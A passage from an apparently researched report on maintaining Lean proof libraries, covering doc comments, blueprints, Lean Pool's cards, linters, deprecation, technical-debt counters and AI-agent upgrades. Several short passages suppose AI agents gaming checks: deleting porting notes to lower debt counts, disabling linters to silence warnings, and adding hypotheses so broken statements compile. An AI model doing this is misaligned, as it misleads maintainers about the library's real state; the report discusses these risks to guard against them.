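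Contributors have disagreed about whether compulsory comments help. In 2022, the linter began to require a comment on every field of a structure, such as each axiom in the definition of a group. Barton (2022), in *docBlame*, compared the results to a programmer's comment "add 1 to i" beside code that adds 1 to i, and argued that such filler displaces good documentation. Mario Carneiro, another contributor, replied that "too much docs is a problem I wish we had". Carneiro said that requiring people to write anything at all had greatly improved the library, and that nobody would write the good comments without the rule.

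AI agents can easily cause that problem, because they can write a grammatical comment for every declaration in a million-line library. Barton's objection is therefore stronger for AI-written libraries than it was in 2022.

### Blueprints

A blueprint is an informal proof divided into small steps and linked to the formal proof. Each definition, lemma and theorem is a node with a label, text in ordinary mathematical language, and a link to one or more Lean declarations. A graph shows which nodes depend on which. Authors often write the blueprint before the Lean code so contributors can see which steps remain.

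leanprover's *Verso Blueprint* (2026) is a package for writing blueprints in Verso, Lean's own documentation system. With it, an author could describe the theorem about even numbers from the start of this report as follows:

```md
:::definition "even_number" (lean := "Even")
A number is even if it has the form r + r.
:::

:::theorem "sum_of_evens" (lean := "even_add_even")
The sum of two {uses "even_number"}[even numbers] is even.
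:::
```

The `lean` entries name the formal declarations, and `uses` adds a link in the graph from the theorem to the definition. The package works out progress from the Lean code, so a declaration that still contains `sorry` counts as incomplete. It does not compare the English sentence with the Lean statement, so the summary page would still show the second node as complete if an author linked it to `isEven_add`, the theorem based on a faulty definition under which 7 is even.

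The graph can still expose mistakes that a reader would miss in the code. *ci action overview* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who noticed in January 2026 that the final theorems of a project on Erdős problem 392 had no connection to the rest of its blueprint. Such a gap, which a reader can see without opening any proof, may only mean that someone forgot to record a link. But it may also mean that a final theorem needs none of the preparatory lemmas, in which case it may be much easier than the theorem intended.

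The Lean FRO plans to turn Verso Blueprints from a prototype into a dependable tool between September 2026 and February 2027. The measures of success in its roadmap are the number of active users and the documents people publish with the tool. Someone will still have to write the informal text, and AI assistance with this is not yet reliable. *FormalTCS* (2026) describes a benchmark in theoretical computer science for which experts corrected drafts made with the help of language models. They revised 24 per cent of the blueprints, compared with 13 per cent of the informal proofs.

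### Lean Pool's cards and exposition site

Blueprints suit a project whose authors plan it together. Lean Pool, whose projects come from many sources, instead asks for a short card with each one. According to Ilin, a card must give:

- the authors and a primary source, such as a paper;
- the provenance of the proofs (human, AI or mixed);
- subject tags;
- the main formal results, each with an informal statement.

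Automatic checks confirm that every card has these parts and that each main result exists in the Lean code. An auditor can therefore quickly see what a project is supposed to prove and whether a person wrote the proofs. Mathlib's comments do not record whether a person wrote a proof, which hardly mattered when people wrote nearly everything.

The exposition site combines the cards with information that a program extracts from the code. In September 2026, it covered 203 projects and 173,362 declarations (124,412 of them theorems or lemmas), with about 1.39 million dependency links between declarations. A reader who selects Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, for instance, gets an informal description, the Lean statement, and links to the source and the reference pages. The reader can also follow that project's graph of 7,522 declarations from the theorem down to the definitions.

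Most of this material is formal, however. The 211 projects in Ilin's count had 837 main results, about four each, and 193,862 declarations, so the card requirement provides an informal statement for roughly one declaration in 230. Starting with the main results is sensible because an auditor has to understand them first, but the definitions they rely on are explained only by whatever comments their authors wrote.

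The cards can also become inaccurate after a project enters the archive. When AI agents helped move Lean Pool to Lean 4.34.0, the repairs strengthened some auxiliary hypotheses. The new statements compiled, but a successful build doesn't guarantee that each one is equivalent to the old one. A program can detect that a main result has disappeared, but the informal statement has to be reread to check whether it still fits the formal one. Lean Pool has used language models for this check, and Palomar, a registry of Lean results, also uses them.

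Ilin wrote one page of the paper describing the archive, considered it enough to convey the main idea, and left nearly all the rest to AI, including the sections on documentation. The counts come from stored records and can be recomputed, so they deserve more weight than the paper's general remarks about how easily readers can find and understand results.

### A true theorem with a false comment

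A comment can be clear and still promise more than its theorem proves:

```lean
/-- On the interval [0, 1), the powers xⁿ converge uniformly to 0:
for every ε > 0, they are all smaller than ε once n is large enough. -/
theorem exists_forall_pow_lt (x ε : ℝ) (hx₀ : 0 ≤ x) (hx₁ : x < 1)
    (hε : 0 < ε) : ∃ N : ℕ, ∀ n ≥ N, x ^ n < ε := by
  obtain ⟨N, hN⟩ := exists_pow_lt_of_lt_one hε hx₁
  exact ⟨N, fun n hn => (pow_le_pow_of_le_one hx₀ hx₁.le hn).trans_lt hN⟩
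```

The theorem fixes x before it produces N, so N may depend on x. For ε = 1/2, the powers of x stay below 1/2 from n = 7 onwards when x = 0.9, but only from n = 69 when x = 0.99 and from n = 693 when x = 0.999. Uniform convergence would require one N that works for every x in the interval. No such N exists, because for any positive N, the Nth root of 1/2 lies in the interval and its Nth power is exactly 1/2.

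The comment is false, although the theorem below it is true and fully proved. The interval, limit and ε in the comment are right, and only the word "uniformly" and the phrase "they are all" are wrong. A linter would accept the comment, and so might a reader who knows the subject but is skimming, because uniform convergence is often what one needs. An AI agent that used the comment to plan a longer proof would get stuck when it tried to apply the theorem, but a person who cited the result in a paper would get no such warning.

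Some real mismatches between comments and code are cruder. In February 2026, Paris (2026), in *Potentially useful results from an AI-assisted formalization*, offered the Mathlib community material from a repository of about 28,800 lines, written by agents running Claude Opus 4.6. The number theorist David Loeffler opened one of the files and found a definition with the comment "Fejér kernel identity" and a textbook reference. The code below the comment amounted to "for every positive y and every x, True", which contains no identity. This definition would satisfy `doc_blame`, which checks only that a comment exists. Paris replied that the repository also had 981 proved theorems and lemmas, and that such definitions marked work for the agents to continue, but the comment did not indicate this.

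Subtler mismatches can get past experts. Tao (2026), in *A small cautionary tale with autoformalization*, describes an inequality from a project on the prime number theorem. GitHub Copilot had translated the informal text into Lean, and the AI system AlphaProof quickly proved the result. The informal version contained n^(3/2), but in the Lean version 3/2 was a division of natural numbers, which rounds down to 1, so the term became n^1. Tao took the blame for not reviewing the translation carefully enough, and explained that it had compiled and "looked" right. Tao added that a human formalizer might have noticed that the lemma was suspiciously easy to prove.

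Tao expected that someone would have found the mistake anyway when they tried to use the lemma. A project's final theorem lacks this safeguard, because nothing later in the project uses it. Most of the main results on Lean Pool's cards are final theorems, so their informal statements need careful review more than most comments do.

### How well language models describe formal statements

*AIProver* explains that translating Lean into English should be easier than the reverse, because a formal statement already contains every hypothesis, type and quantifier the writer has to express. An informal theorem often leaves out assumptions, such as that a ring is commutative, and a model that formalizes it has to guess them. Descriptions of formal code go wrong mainly by leaving something out or departing from the exact meaning, and a second reader can catch both errors by comparing the description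 with the code. The project used one model to write informal versions of Lean and Mizar proofs and another, trained to judge whether Lean code matches an informal statement, to check each draft.

The revision rates in *FormalTCS* fit this account. Experts revised 31 per cent of the formal theorem statements and 13 per cent of the informal proofs. However, the drafts were based on research papers, so these figures do not directly measure how well a model describes existing code.

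One way to test a description is to try rebuilding the theorem from it. *TheoremGraph* (2026) did this with 24 theorems new in one Mathlib release. A small model, Qwen3-8B, described each Lean statement without seeing the theorem's name. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then tried to write the Lean statement from the description, with up to three attempts at compiling it. About ten of the 24 failed in every version of the experiment, which suggests that some descriptions did not determine the statement. Sonnet may also have failed on some good descriptions, and much stronger models now exist, so this result is not an error rate for AI-written comments. It does show that a description can be readable but too vague to audit against.

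Meek and colleagues designed a similar test to check whether AI-written Lean code matched a textbook. A model that hasn't seen the textbook translates the Lean statement back into ordinary mathematics, with instructions not to drop or add hypotheses. A judge then compares the translation with the textbook's statement. This test would probably expose the error in the comment about uniform convergence, because a careful translator would write "for each x".

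However, the translator sees the declaration's name and statement, but not the definitions behind the statement. Given `isEven_add`, it would very likely write that the sum of two even numbers is even. The judge would find a perfect match and miss the faulty definition. *AIProver* tells its writer to expand the definitions that a theorem uses. An accurate description would then begin "if m and n are each twice a rational number", and the mistake would be obvious. Expanding every definition in a research-level theorem would produce many pages, so someone has to decide where to stop.

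Other projects ask a model to look for mismatches directly. *Lean-GAP* (2026), a collection of algebra exercises in Lean, gives its AI judge the textbook exercise and the Lean file, and tells it to ignore doc strings. The judge must also give a score of zero if the conclusion is merely `True`, which would catch Paris's Fejér identity. The instructions for an AI checker in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) include a harder example. An exercise asks for an indefinite integral, with "+ C" at the end, and the Lean version has an integral sign and a C in the same places. But Lean's `∫ x, f x` is a definite integral, so the two look almost identical but have different meanings.

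AI and human reviewers can also raise false alarms. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) re-examined 54 Lean statements that compiled but that its evaluation had rejected as unfaithful. Nine of the rejections gave a wrong reason. Lean could refute four of these reasons but could not settle the other five, because three depended on whether a definition matched the textbook's and two needed a theorem about Riemann integrals that Mathlib does not have. Four of the 54 rejected statements were provably equivalent to versions that human reviewers had accepted. A maintainer who acted on every warning would waste time on correct entries.

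### Explanations on demand

If models can describe formal code well, a library may not need to store many descriptions. Readers could ask for an explanation of any declaration, suited to their level and based on the current version of the code. A newcomer could ask for every symbol to be explained, while an expert might ask only how a definition differs from the standard one. This would avoid outdated comments such as those Broshi found. It would also remove the labour of writing and maintaining comments, which was van Doorn and colleagues' main reason for leaving most theorems without them.

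An explanation derived from the code cannot replace a record of what the author intended, however. A model that reads the definition of `IsEven` can only guess from the name that the author wanted the ordinary even numbers. If the library also has a comment stating this intention, written before the code or taken from a textbook, a reader can compare it with the definition to check for mistakes. A comment that an agent generates from the finished code does not allow this check, because it will agree with the code even where the code is wrong. The same limit applies to the design decisions in file summaries, because code can show which definition an author chose but seldom why.

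It also matters whether the model that explains the code is independent of the one that wrote it. Suppose one model writes the formal statement, its comment and, later, the explanation that an auditor requests. If it treated 3/2 as an ordinary fraction when it wrote the code, it may do so again in the explanation, and the auditor would then have three matching texts from one source. A fresh session of the same model may avoid the error, particularly if it cannot see the comment, but it still has the tendencies that led to the mistake. A different model is a better choice, though models trained on similar material can misread the same notation.

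It is unclear how often this happens, but some precautions take little effort. A library can keep the original informal claim and its source, as Lean Pool's cards do. For the main results, a different model can then describe the formal statement with the important definitions expanded and the comments and names hidden. The auditor compares this description with the stored claim and opens the Lean code wherever they differ. Agreement is some evidence that the formal statement matches the claim.

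## Refactoring, deprecation and technical debt

Lean rechecks a proof whenever something it depends on changes, so it reports an error when a proof becomes outdated, whereas a comment can become outdated without anyone noticing. A theorem that compiled last month may therefore fail today, even though it is still true and nobody has edited it. Maintainers constantly change correct material and then have to repair whatever breaks.

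Morrison (2026), in *Adapting Mathlib to `v4.29.0-rc1`*, reported a comparison by another Lean developer, Henrik Böving, between Mathlib and a version about three months older. It showed 325,220 lines inserted and 142,632 deleted across 8,160 files. An edited line counts as both a deletion and an insertion, so much of this was probably revision of existing material.

### Why correct code has to change

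A contributor may find that a lemma about real numbers holds in any ordered field, or that a file has grown too large and should be split in two. A new version of Lean comes out every month. Some changes are made only to improve speed, including two of Mathlib's largest reorganisations.

Both concerned type classes, which Mathlib uses to record what structure an object has. `CommMonoid M` means that M has a commutative multiplication with an identity, and `PartialOrder M` means that M has an order. When a theorem requires one of these facts, Lean searches for it. Mathlib used to have a combined class for each pairing of algebra with order, such as `OrderedCommMonoid` and `LinearOrderedCommGroup`. With m kinds of algebraic structure and n kinds of order, this design can require m × n combined classes. A search for a plain `CommMonoid` had to go through the combined classes too. Failed searches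 were the slowest, because a search fails only after Lean has tried every possibility.

Yuyang Zhao replaced the combined classes with a single extra one, `IsOrderedMonoid`, which states that the order and the multiplication fit together:

```lean
-- before
variable [OrderedCommMonoid M]
-- after
variable [CommMonoid M] [PartialOrder M] [IsOrderedMonoid M]
```

An author can now move from ordered monoids to ordered groups just by changing `CommMonoid` to `CommGroup`. Baanen and colleagues report that the refactor allowing this cut the time Lean spends on class searches by 20 per cent and made Mathlib compile 6 per cent faster. Anne Baanen similarly refactored the classes for structure-preserving maps. Before that, a failed attempt to treat an object as a function could trigger a search through all of those classes and then the algebraic ones. The second refactor sped up class searches by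 33 per cent and cut the processor instructions in a full build by 19 per cent.

Both changes altered the hypotheses of many theorems, though neither corrected a false one. The kernel confirmed that the new versions had proofs but did not compare them with the old versions, so a person who had studied `OrderedCommMonoid` before the change has to read three classes after it.

Mathlib contributors knowingly accept the disruption that refactoring causes. In a 2023 discussion, Ruben Van de Velde called contributors' willingness to change even central parts of the library one of Mathlib's great advantages, but said it also had clear negative effects on the projects that depend on it. Baanen and colleagues point out that a project that can't keep up with the changes may become unable to contribute its results to Mathlib.

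### Renaming a lemma, step by step

Most of these breakages are simple, and the commonest kind is a new name. Suppose a library defines doubling and proves one fact about it:

```lean
def double (n : ℕ) : ℕ := n + n

theorem double_eq (n : ℕ) : double n = 2 * n := by
  unfold double; omega
```

Under the naming convention, `double_eq_two_mul` would be a better name, because it describes both sides of the equation. But if `double_eq` simply disappeared, every proof that uses it would fail, including proofs in projects that the contributor has never heard of. Mathlib's *Library Style Guidelines* therefore require the old name to remain for a time as a deprecated alias:

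```lean
theorem double_eq_two_mul (n : ℕ) : double n = 2 * n := by
  unfold double; omega

@[deprecated (since := "2026-12-01")] alias double_eq := double_eq_two_mul
```

The change then goes through four steps:

1. The contributor renames the theorem and adds the alias, by hand or with a script.
2. An automatic comment on the pull request lists the renamed lemmas, so that reviewers can check that each old name has an alias.
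3. Once the change is in Mathlib, old proofs still compile, but Lean gives a warning that names the replacement.
4. After six months, maintainers may delete the alias. Any proof that still uses `double_eq` then fails.

If a theorem has no direct replacement, the author leaves it in place and attaches a message that explains what to use instead.

Programs can also read the aliases. In a 2025 talk, Rothgang lists a prototype command that replaces deprecated names automatically. In *Porting between Lean versions*, a discussion started by Spitters (2025), Fabian Glöckle describes a script that collects Mathlib's aliases into a dictionary of old and new names. Glöckle was using it to update NuminaMath-Lean, a large collection of proofs, one pattern at a time. An AI agent could easily do the same work, so renaming should remain manageable however large a library becomes.

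The guidelines discourage, but allow, renaming X to Y and W to X in the same change, and X then needs no deprecation marker. This exception matters to an auditor when X is a definition, because a theorem in another project might still compile even though its statement has changed meaning. Little can go wrong if X is a theorem, since an old proof that uses X either fails or still proves its statement.

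### Moving a file

An alias doesn't help when a whole file moves, because Lean reads a file's imports before it gets to any deprecation warnings. A project that imports the old file would stop at its first line. Mathlib's *The deprecated.module linter* describes the solution, which is to keep the old file but empty it of everything except imports and a notice. If a contributor split `Project.Double` into two files, the old one would look like this:

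```lean
import Project.Double.Basic
import Project.Double.Sums

deprecated_module "Split into two files" (since := "2026-12-01")
```

A file that imports `Project.Double` still gets all of its contents, along with a warning on the import line to import the two new files instead.

Rocq also warns about deprecated files, but ties its grace period to versions rather than dates. Its policy is that a project should always be able to work with two successive major versions.

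### Two kinds of linter

These warnings come from linters, and Mathlib has two frameworks for writing them. A syntax linter runs after every command, while the author is typing. It suits rules it can check immediately, such as writing `fun x` instead of the older `λ x`. An environment linter runs on request, usually once the whole project has compiled, and examines the finished declarations. *Lint Together* (Testa, 2025) recommends environment linters for checking interactions between declarations that are far apart.

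The tactic `simp` shows why a library needs the second framework. `simp` simplifies a goal by rewriting it with every available lemma tagged `@[simp]`. Suppose one such lemma simplifies f(x + 0), while another turns x + 0 into x. `simp` will usually remove the zero first, so the lemma about f(x + 0) never applies. Each lemma looks sensible in its own file, and the conflict appears only when a program checks them together. Baanen and colleagues counted 26 syntax linters in Mathlib in 2025, 10 more in the packages it uses, and 17 environment linters.

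Several of these linters make later changes safer. One requires an author to mark off the part of a proof that deals with each remaining goal, so that a maintainer can see which part broke. Another warns if a `section` has no matching `end`. Authors use sections to declare shared variables and hypotheses, and it is easy to leave out the `end` when moving code to another file. The hypotheses then continue to apply and can change the meaning of later statements.

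An author can also switch off a linter for a particular declaration, which is the easiest way for an AI agent to get rid of a warning. The AI-maintained archives therefore restrict such exemptions. Lean Pool rejects them in its projects, and Tau Ceti keeps a list of existing exemptions and rejects new ones, according to Ilin.

### A brittle proof and its repair

Renaming causes obvious failures with obvious repairs. Changes to automation are harder to deal with, because a proof that uses `simp` doesn't name the lemmas it depends on. Here is a short proof with this weakness:

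```lean
theorem double_add_zero (m n : ℕ) (h : m = n) : double (m + 0) = 2 * n := by
  simp
  rw [double_eq_two_mul, h]
```

At present, `simp` removes the `+ 0` and leaves the goal `double m = 2 * n`. Then `rw` makes two exact replacements, `double m` by `2 * m` and `m` by `n`, making the two sides identical.

Suppose somebody adds the label `@[simp]` to `double_eq_two_mul`. This is a reasonable improvement, since it lets `simp` deal with doubling everywhere. But in this proof, `simp` now turns the goal into `2 * m = 2 * n`, cancels the 2 and leaves `m = n`. The next line uses `rw` to replace `double`, which no longer occurs in the goal, so the proof fails. The person who added the label may never have seen this theorem, and whoever repairs the proof sees an error on a line that nobody has changed.

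Mathlib's *The "flexible" linter* classifies tactics to prevent this. A rigid tactic, such as `rw`, needs a particular input and gives a predictable output. A flexible tactic, such as `simp`, works on many inputs, and its output may change when the library does. The linter follows each goal and hypothesis through the proof and warns if a rigid tactic acts on one that a flexible tactic has changed. It allows `simp` after `rw`, and one flexible tactic after another. It makes an exception for tactics such as `ring_nf`, which put an expression into a standard form, because their output seldom changes.

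The linter would accept either of these repairs:

```lean
  -- repair 1
  simp only [add_zero]
  rw [double_eq_two_mul, h]

  -- repair 2
  suffices double m = 2 * n by simpa
  rw [double_eq_two_mul, h]
```

The `simp only` version restricts the simplifier to a fixed list of lemmas, so tagging other lemmas with `simp` doesn't affect it. The `suffices` version states the intermediate goal, uses the simplifier to show that this goal is enough, and then proves it. Both are stable, but only the `suffices` version shows readers the goal the proof has reached.

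An AI agent is likely to choose `simp only`, because `simp?` generates the list automatically. In a realistic proof the list may take several lines. Mathlib's guidelines advise against such lists for a `simp` that finishes a goal, since they hide the few important lemmas among many basic ones and break whenever someone renames any of them. The linter can therefore make an AI-written proof keep working for longer without making it any easier to follow.

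If a proof simplifies a hypothesis `h` and then calls `assumption`, which looks for a suitable hypothesis by itself, the flexible linter misses the connection because the code doesn't mention `h`. The linter can also give false alarms. Broshi (2025), in *Flexible linter doesn't trigger on `simp` + `exact`*, shows a warning for a proof that simplifies `h` and then introduces an unrelated number with the same name.

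Following the linter's advice doesn't always prevent a failure. In February 2026, Shubakur Mitra reported that a proof about lists had stopped working after an upgrade from Lean 4.27 to a test version of 4.29. The proof used `simp`, then `rw`, then `simp` again, which is the pattern the linter discourages. The `rw` still worked, but the final `simp`, which the linter permits, failed.

### Technical debt and how Mathlib counts it

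Mitra's proof failed during one of the most disruptive upgrades in Lean's recent history. To decide whether two expressions match, Lean sometimes has to unfold definitions, for example by replacing `double m` with `m + m`. It used to unfold more definitions in arguments that an author leaves for Lean to fill in than it did elsewhere. This extra unfolding made Lean unpredictably slow and let code compile that depended on a definition's internal details when it should have used lemmas about the definition. Version 4.29.0 stopped the extra unfolding by default, so many declarations in Mathlib no longer compiled.

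Lean's release notes of March 2026 describe a way to postpone the repairs. The line `set_option backward.isDefEq.respectTransparency false` restores the old behaviour, for a whole project or for one declaration. One script compiles a project and adds the line wherever that fixes an error, and another removes it wherever the code no longer needs it. Morrison asked contributors to attach the line to single declarations where possible, so that maintainers could track what remained. Morrison also warned that many, but not all, of these lines marked real problems in Mathlib.

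Technical debt, a term Ward Cunningham introduced in 1992, refers to shortcuts that save time at first but slow down later work until someone repairs them. Mathlib took on a great deal of it between 2021 and 2023, when its community moved the library from Lean 3 to Lean 4, in effect a different language. The main effort covered about a million lines in ten months. To keep up that pace, contributors wrote "porting notes" wherever a faithful translation did not work, and left the problem for later.

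Baanen and colleagues reported well over 5,000 notes when the move ended in summer 2023. By 2025 the number had fallen to about 1,500. Pietro Monticone had sorted and classified the notes in early 2024, and Baanen, Morrison and Johan Commelin dealt with more than two thirds of them in the first three months of 2025. Many needed little work by then because newer versions of Lean had made the workarounds unnecessary. Postponing a repair can therefore save effort, as long as someone has recorded where it is needed.

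A program counts the known debt in Mathlib every week and posts the result to the community's chat. Some of the figures from *Technical Debt Counters* (github mathlib4 bot, 2024) show what happened in the first month:

| Item | 10 June 2024 | 8 July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Porting notes | 7,371 | 6,853 |
| Backwards-compatibility flags | 51 | 10 |
| Adaptation notes (workarounds for newer versions of Lean 4) | 77 | 137 |
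| Files with `autoImplicit` switched on | 151 | 102 |
| Uses of `erw`, a more forceful `rw` | 1,930 | 1,939 |
| Exceptions to the documentation rules | 961 | 958 |
| Large files | 93 | 95 |

The `autoImplicit` row matters most for the meaning of statements. With that option on, Lean may treat an undeclared name as a new variable, so a theorem with a misspelt name can compile. From the end of June, Rothgang submitted pull requests that switched the option off folder by folder, and announced them in the same discussion as the counts. Nobody announced a similar effort for `erw`, and its count hardly changed.

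Some of the changes were artefacts of the counting. The count of adaptation notes rose partly because the program had at first missed notes in a different format. The number of lines in an old folder called `Init` rose by 462 in one week because somebody had added a comment to each file saying that the community intended to remove it.

A linter can sometimes stop a kind of technical debt from building up again. In June 2024, contributors noticed that many deprecated names had no date, so nobody could tell when to delete them. Commelin compared repeated clean-ups to "mopping while the tap is open". A new linter made the date compulsory, and a program added 157 missing dates in 54 files. The item disappeared from the weekly report.

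*Relative technical debt in PRs* (Testa, 2024) reports that, since November 2024, every pull request has also shown how it would change these counts. Reviewers can therefore refuse new debt before it enters the library, but they may still be slow to accept repairs. In June 2024, a clean-up by Rothgang had waited two weeks for review when Morrison submitted another that did much the same. Morrison no longer looked at the "impossibly long" queue.

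Baanen and colleagues see a risk in counting technical debt. They cite Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, and observe that the community tends to work on the debt it counts and overlook the rest. Their examples of uncounted debt are top-level folders that are no longer sensibly arranged and unwritten policies. Contributors list such problems in a separate discussion, where no program measures progress.

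AI agents increase this risk. A porting note is only a comment, so an agent that has to reduce the count could delete the note and leave the workaround. The file would still compile and the weekly report would show an improvement, but the library would lose the record of the problem. A person could do this too, but would usually understand why the note was there.

### What happened when AI agents upgraded Lean Pool

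Lean Pool's projects must all work with the same versions of Lean and Mathlib. When new versions appear, a program first compiles every project unchanged. It then assigns each failing project to an AI agent, combines the agents' repairs, builds the whole archive and opens a draft pull request. Ilin gives the results for six upgrades. In the version numbers, "rc" means a release candidate, a test version issued before the final release.

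| Upgrade | Projects tested | Failed to compile | Share | Lines changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.30.0-rc2 to 4.31.0-rc1 | 59 | 44 | 75% | 25,583 |
| 4.31.0-rc1 to 4.32.0-rc1 | 91 | 58 | 64% | 5,653 |
| 4.32.0-rc1 to 4.33.0-rc1 | 143 | 100 | 70% | 11,690 |
| 4.33.0-rc1 to 4.33.0-rc2 | 145 | 19 | 13% | 5,221 |
| 4.33.0-rc2 to 4.34.0-rc1 | 148 | 3 | 2% | 4,676 |
| 4.34.0-rc1 to 4.34.0 | 191 | 97 | 51% | 5,951 |

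In four of the six upgrades, at least half of the projects stopped compiling. An unmaintained archive would soon contain mostly broken code, even though every theorem in it once had a complete proof. Each upgrade changed both Lean and Mathlib, so the table does not show which caused the failures. According to the release notes for Lean 4.33.0, the change most likely to need attention is a further tightening of the rules on unfolding. This may account for some of the 100 failures at that upgrade.

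The line counts include general tidying of projects that still compiled, which is why an upgrade with only three failures could change 4,676 lines. Even so, the repairs were small compared with the archive. The last upgrade changed 5,951 lines, counting additions and deletions separately, in an archive of about 3.2 million lines.

Ilin reports that in that upgrade each of the 97 failing projects got its own repair job, and 95 of the jobs succeeded. The two that failed concerned Gödel's incompleteness theorems and the fundamental groups of graphs. Some successful jobs still left repairs unfinished. Further work with AI agents removed the remaining errors and warnings and adapted shared code to changes in Mathlib, after which the whole archive compiled. Nobody recorded how much human time or money the upgrades took, so it is hard to say how much labour the agents saved.

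Some repairs also changed statements. The strengthened hypotheses mentioned in the previous section concerned measurability, sigma-finiteness (a condition on the size of a measure space) and maximality. Such a change may be unavoidable if Mathlib's lemma now requires the same hypothesis, but anyone who checked the earlier statement has to check the new one.

When a pull request modifies a file, a tool in Lean Pool summarizes the statements that have changed, so an auditor could read only those and skip the repaired proofs. The summary would not be enough if Mathlib had changed a definition, because the statement in Lean Pool would then look the same as before but mean something different.

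### Shorter proofs are not always faster or clearer

Lean Pool's agents and contributors also rewrite proofs that already work, to make them shorter or faster to check. Lean users call the shortening of proofs "golfing". Ilin rebuilt the whole archive before and after five such changes:

| Change | Lines removed | Build time (minutes) | Difference | Peak memory (GiB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler proof searches | 511 | 5.30 → 5.25 | 1.1% shorter | 15.6 → 15.6 |
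| Shortening across the archive | 45,217 | 16.11 → 15.59 | 3.3% shorter | 26.1 → 26.9 |
| Golfing by a contributor | 12,515 | 21.83 → 23.01 | 5.4% longer | 25.9 → 24.6 |
| Simpler computed certificates | 513 | 30.22 → 29.13 | 3.6% shorter | 21.0 → 20.9 |
| Less work for Lean in reading proofs | 54,965 | 28.46 → 26.82 | 5.8% shorter | 19.8 → 19.6 |

One change removed 12,515 lines and made the build slower, while another removed only 513 and made it faster. A shortened proof can take Lean longer to check if a single powerful tactic has to find steps that the author used to write out. Ilin built each version only once, so some of these small differences in build time may be due to chance. Results for single projects show more strongly that the number of lines removed does not predict the change in build time. A project on quantum parallel repetition lost only 32 lines, but its compilation time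 fell from 142 to 86 seconds.

None of these figures measures how easy the proofs are to read. Golfing can help a reader if it replaces a long repeated argument with an existing lemma, but it can also remove the only explanation of how a proof works. For example, an agent could shorten the second repair of `double_add_zero` to `simp [double_eq_two_mul, h]`, which is still fairly robust but no longer displays the intermediate goal. This hardly matters for a two-line theorem, but when a proof of several hundred lines breaks, the displayed goals may be all a maintainer has to work from.

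The counts can also make useful work look bad. One refactor of Lean Pool's Navier–Stokes project added lemmas and interfaces for other projects to use, but increased compilation time by about 1 per cent. An agent that had to minimise lines and compilation time would have no reason to make such a change.

### Continuous updates in Tau Ceti

Tau Ceti follows Mathlib much more closely than Lean Pool does. Every hour, a program looks for the newest version of Mathlib that has compiled successfully and opens a single pull request to adopt it. The target version then stays fixed while AI workers repair Tau Ceti, and the program saves partial repairs between sessions. The update must pass all the automatic checks, an axiom audit and an AI review before it enters the library. The program chooses another target only after that.

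Small, frequent updates give a worker fewer Mathlib changes to consider when it looks for the cause of an error. But they leave people little time to examine a repair before the next one arrives. Tau Ceti limits ordinary pull requests to 3,000 added lines, though it exempts these updates.

The project also tries to keep new work from crowding out maintenance. By default, each worker looks for repairs and reviews before it starts on new mathematics, and the documentation discourages users from switching this off. Once a day, a program runs every environment linter over the whole library and opens a repair request if a change in one file has caused a warning in another. The instructions for AI reviewers include a section on deprecation.

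Tau Ceti always follows Mathlib on design. This spares it many difficult decisions, but it also means that the best evidence so far about AI maintenance is about adapting to changes made by people. The class-hierarchy refactors were different, because Zhao and Baanen had to notice that a working design was slowing everything down and find a better one that thousands of existing theorems could use. Current agents may well be capable of this, but the upgrade records don't show whether they are.

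### Older libraries and research on proof repair

Like Lean Pool, Isabelle's Archive of Formal Proofs has to keep its entries working with new versions of the proof assistant. Isabelle's developers have tools that test how a change to the system or to a basic theory affects the projects that depend on it. Baanen and colleagues wrote in 2025 that Lean had no such tools yet, though the Lean FRO planned them. The Archive applies its linters only to new submissions, which avoids a huge clean-up of old entries but leaves them below the current standard.

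Most entries in the Archive stand alone, so maintainers can usually repair them one at a time. The same is true of Lean Pool, where 97 agents could work separately on 97 projects. Mizar's library is more tightly connected, and its maintainers revise articles accepted long ago, for example to generalise a theorem or remove one that has become redundant. As in Mathlib, such a revision may require changes to many other articles, and someone has to decide which version the whole library should use.

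A library could also drop whatever stops compiling instead of repairing it. This might suit "merely true", the separate library for AI-generated contributions that Morrison and Commelin have proposed. *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance*, by thequantummilkman, discusses this proposal as a way to relieve Mathlib's reviewers.

Researchers worked on automatic proof repair well before AI agents could maintain whole archives. Baanen and colleagues cite repair tools for Isabelle and Rocq, and a study that classified compatibility problems in the Archive of Formal Proofs. More recent systems, such as APRIL for Lean, train a language model on the error messages from failed proofs. The model proposes a correction and Lean checks it, so a wrong correction only wastes time.

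This safeguard works only while the statement and its definitions stay fixed. If an agent can also edit the statement, it can remove an error by adding a hypothesis, and Lean will accept the result just as it would accept a real repair. A library could let agents change proofs freely but hold any repair that alters a statement or definition until someone has compared the two versions. In Lean Pool's last upgrade, many of the repairs concerned only imports, names and proofs, which suggests that a person would have far less to read than the full 5,951 changed lines.

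## Dependencies between results, files and versions

Anyone who checks a changed statement also needs to know what relies on it. In Lean, a proof can depend on a lemma, a file on other files it imports, a project on a fixed version of a library, and a theorem on axioms. A change can affect one of these dependencies without affecting the others.

### One example with all four

Here is a small project about sequences of natural numbers. Its settings fix the versions of Lean and Mathlib:

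```text
lean-toolchain:   leanprover/lean4:v4.34.0
lakefile.toml:    name = "mathlib"
                  rev = "v4.34.0"
```

The first file defines what it means for a sequence to have an even term, and the second file builds on it:

```lean
-- Project/Terms.lean
import Mathlib.Algebra.Group.Even

def HasEvenTerm (f : ℕ → ℕ) : Prop := ∃ n, Even (f n)

theorem hasEvenTerm_or_not (f : ℕ → ℕ) :
    HasEvenTerm f ∨ ¬ HasEvenTerm f :=
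  Classical.em _
```

```lean
-- Project/Dichotomy.lean
import Project.Terms

theorem hasEvenTerm_or_forall_not_even (f : ℕ → ℕ) :
    HasEvenTerm f ∨ ∀ n, ¬ Even (f n) :=
  (hasEvenTerm_or_not f).imp id fun h n hn => h ⟨n, hn⟩
```

The proof in the second file uses the lemma `hasEvenTerm_or_not`, so the proof would fail if someone deleted the lemma. But the statement doesn't mention the lemma, so a different proof could avoid using it.

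The import line makes everything in `Project.Terms` available. According to Lean's language reference, it also brings in everything that file imports, including indirect imports. The second file can therefore use Mathlib's definition of `Even` without importing it directly.

Only the first proof mentions `Classical`, but `#print axioms` lists the usual three axioms for both theorems. `Classical.em` is the law of excluded middle, which Lean derives from those axioms. The second theorem depends on them through the lemma.

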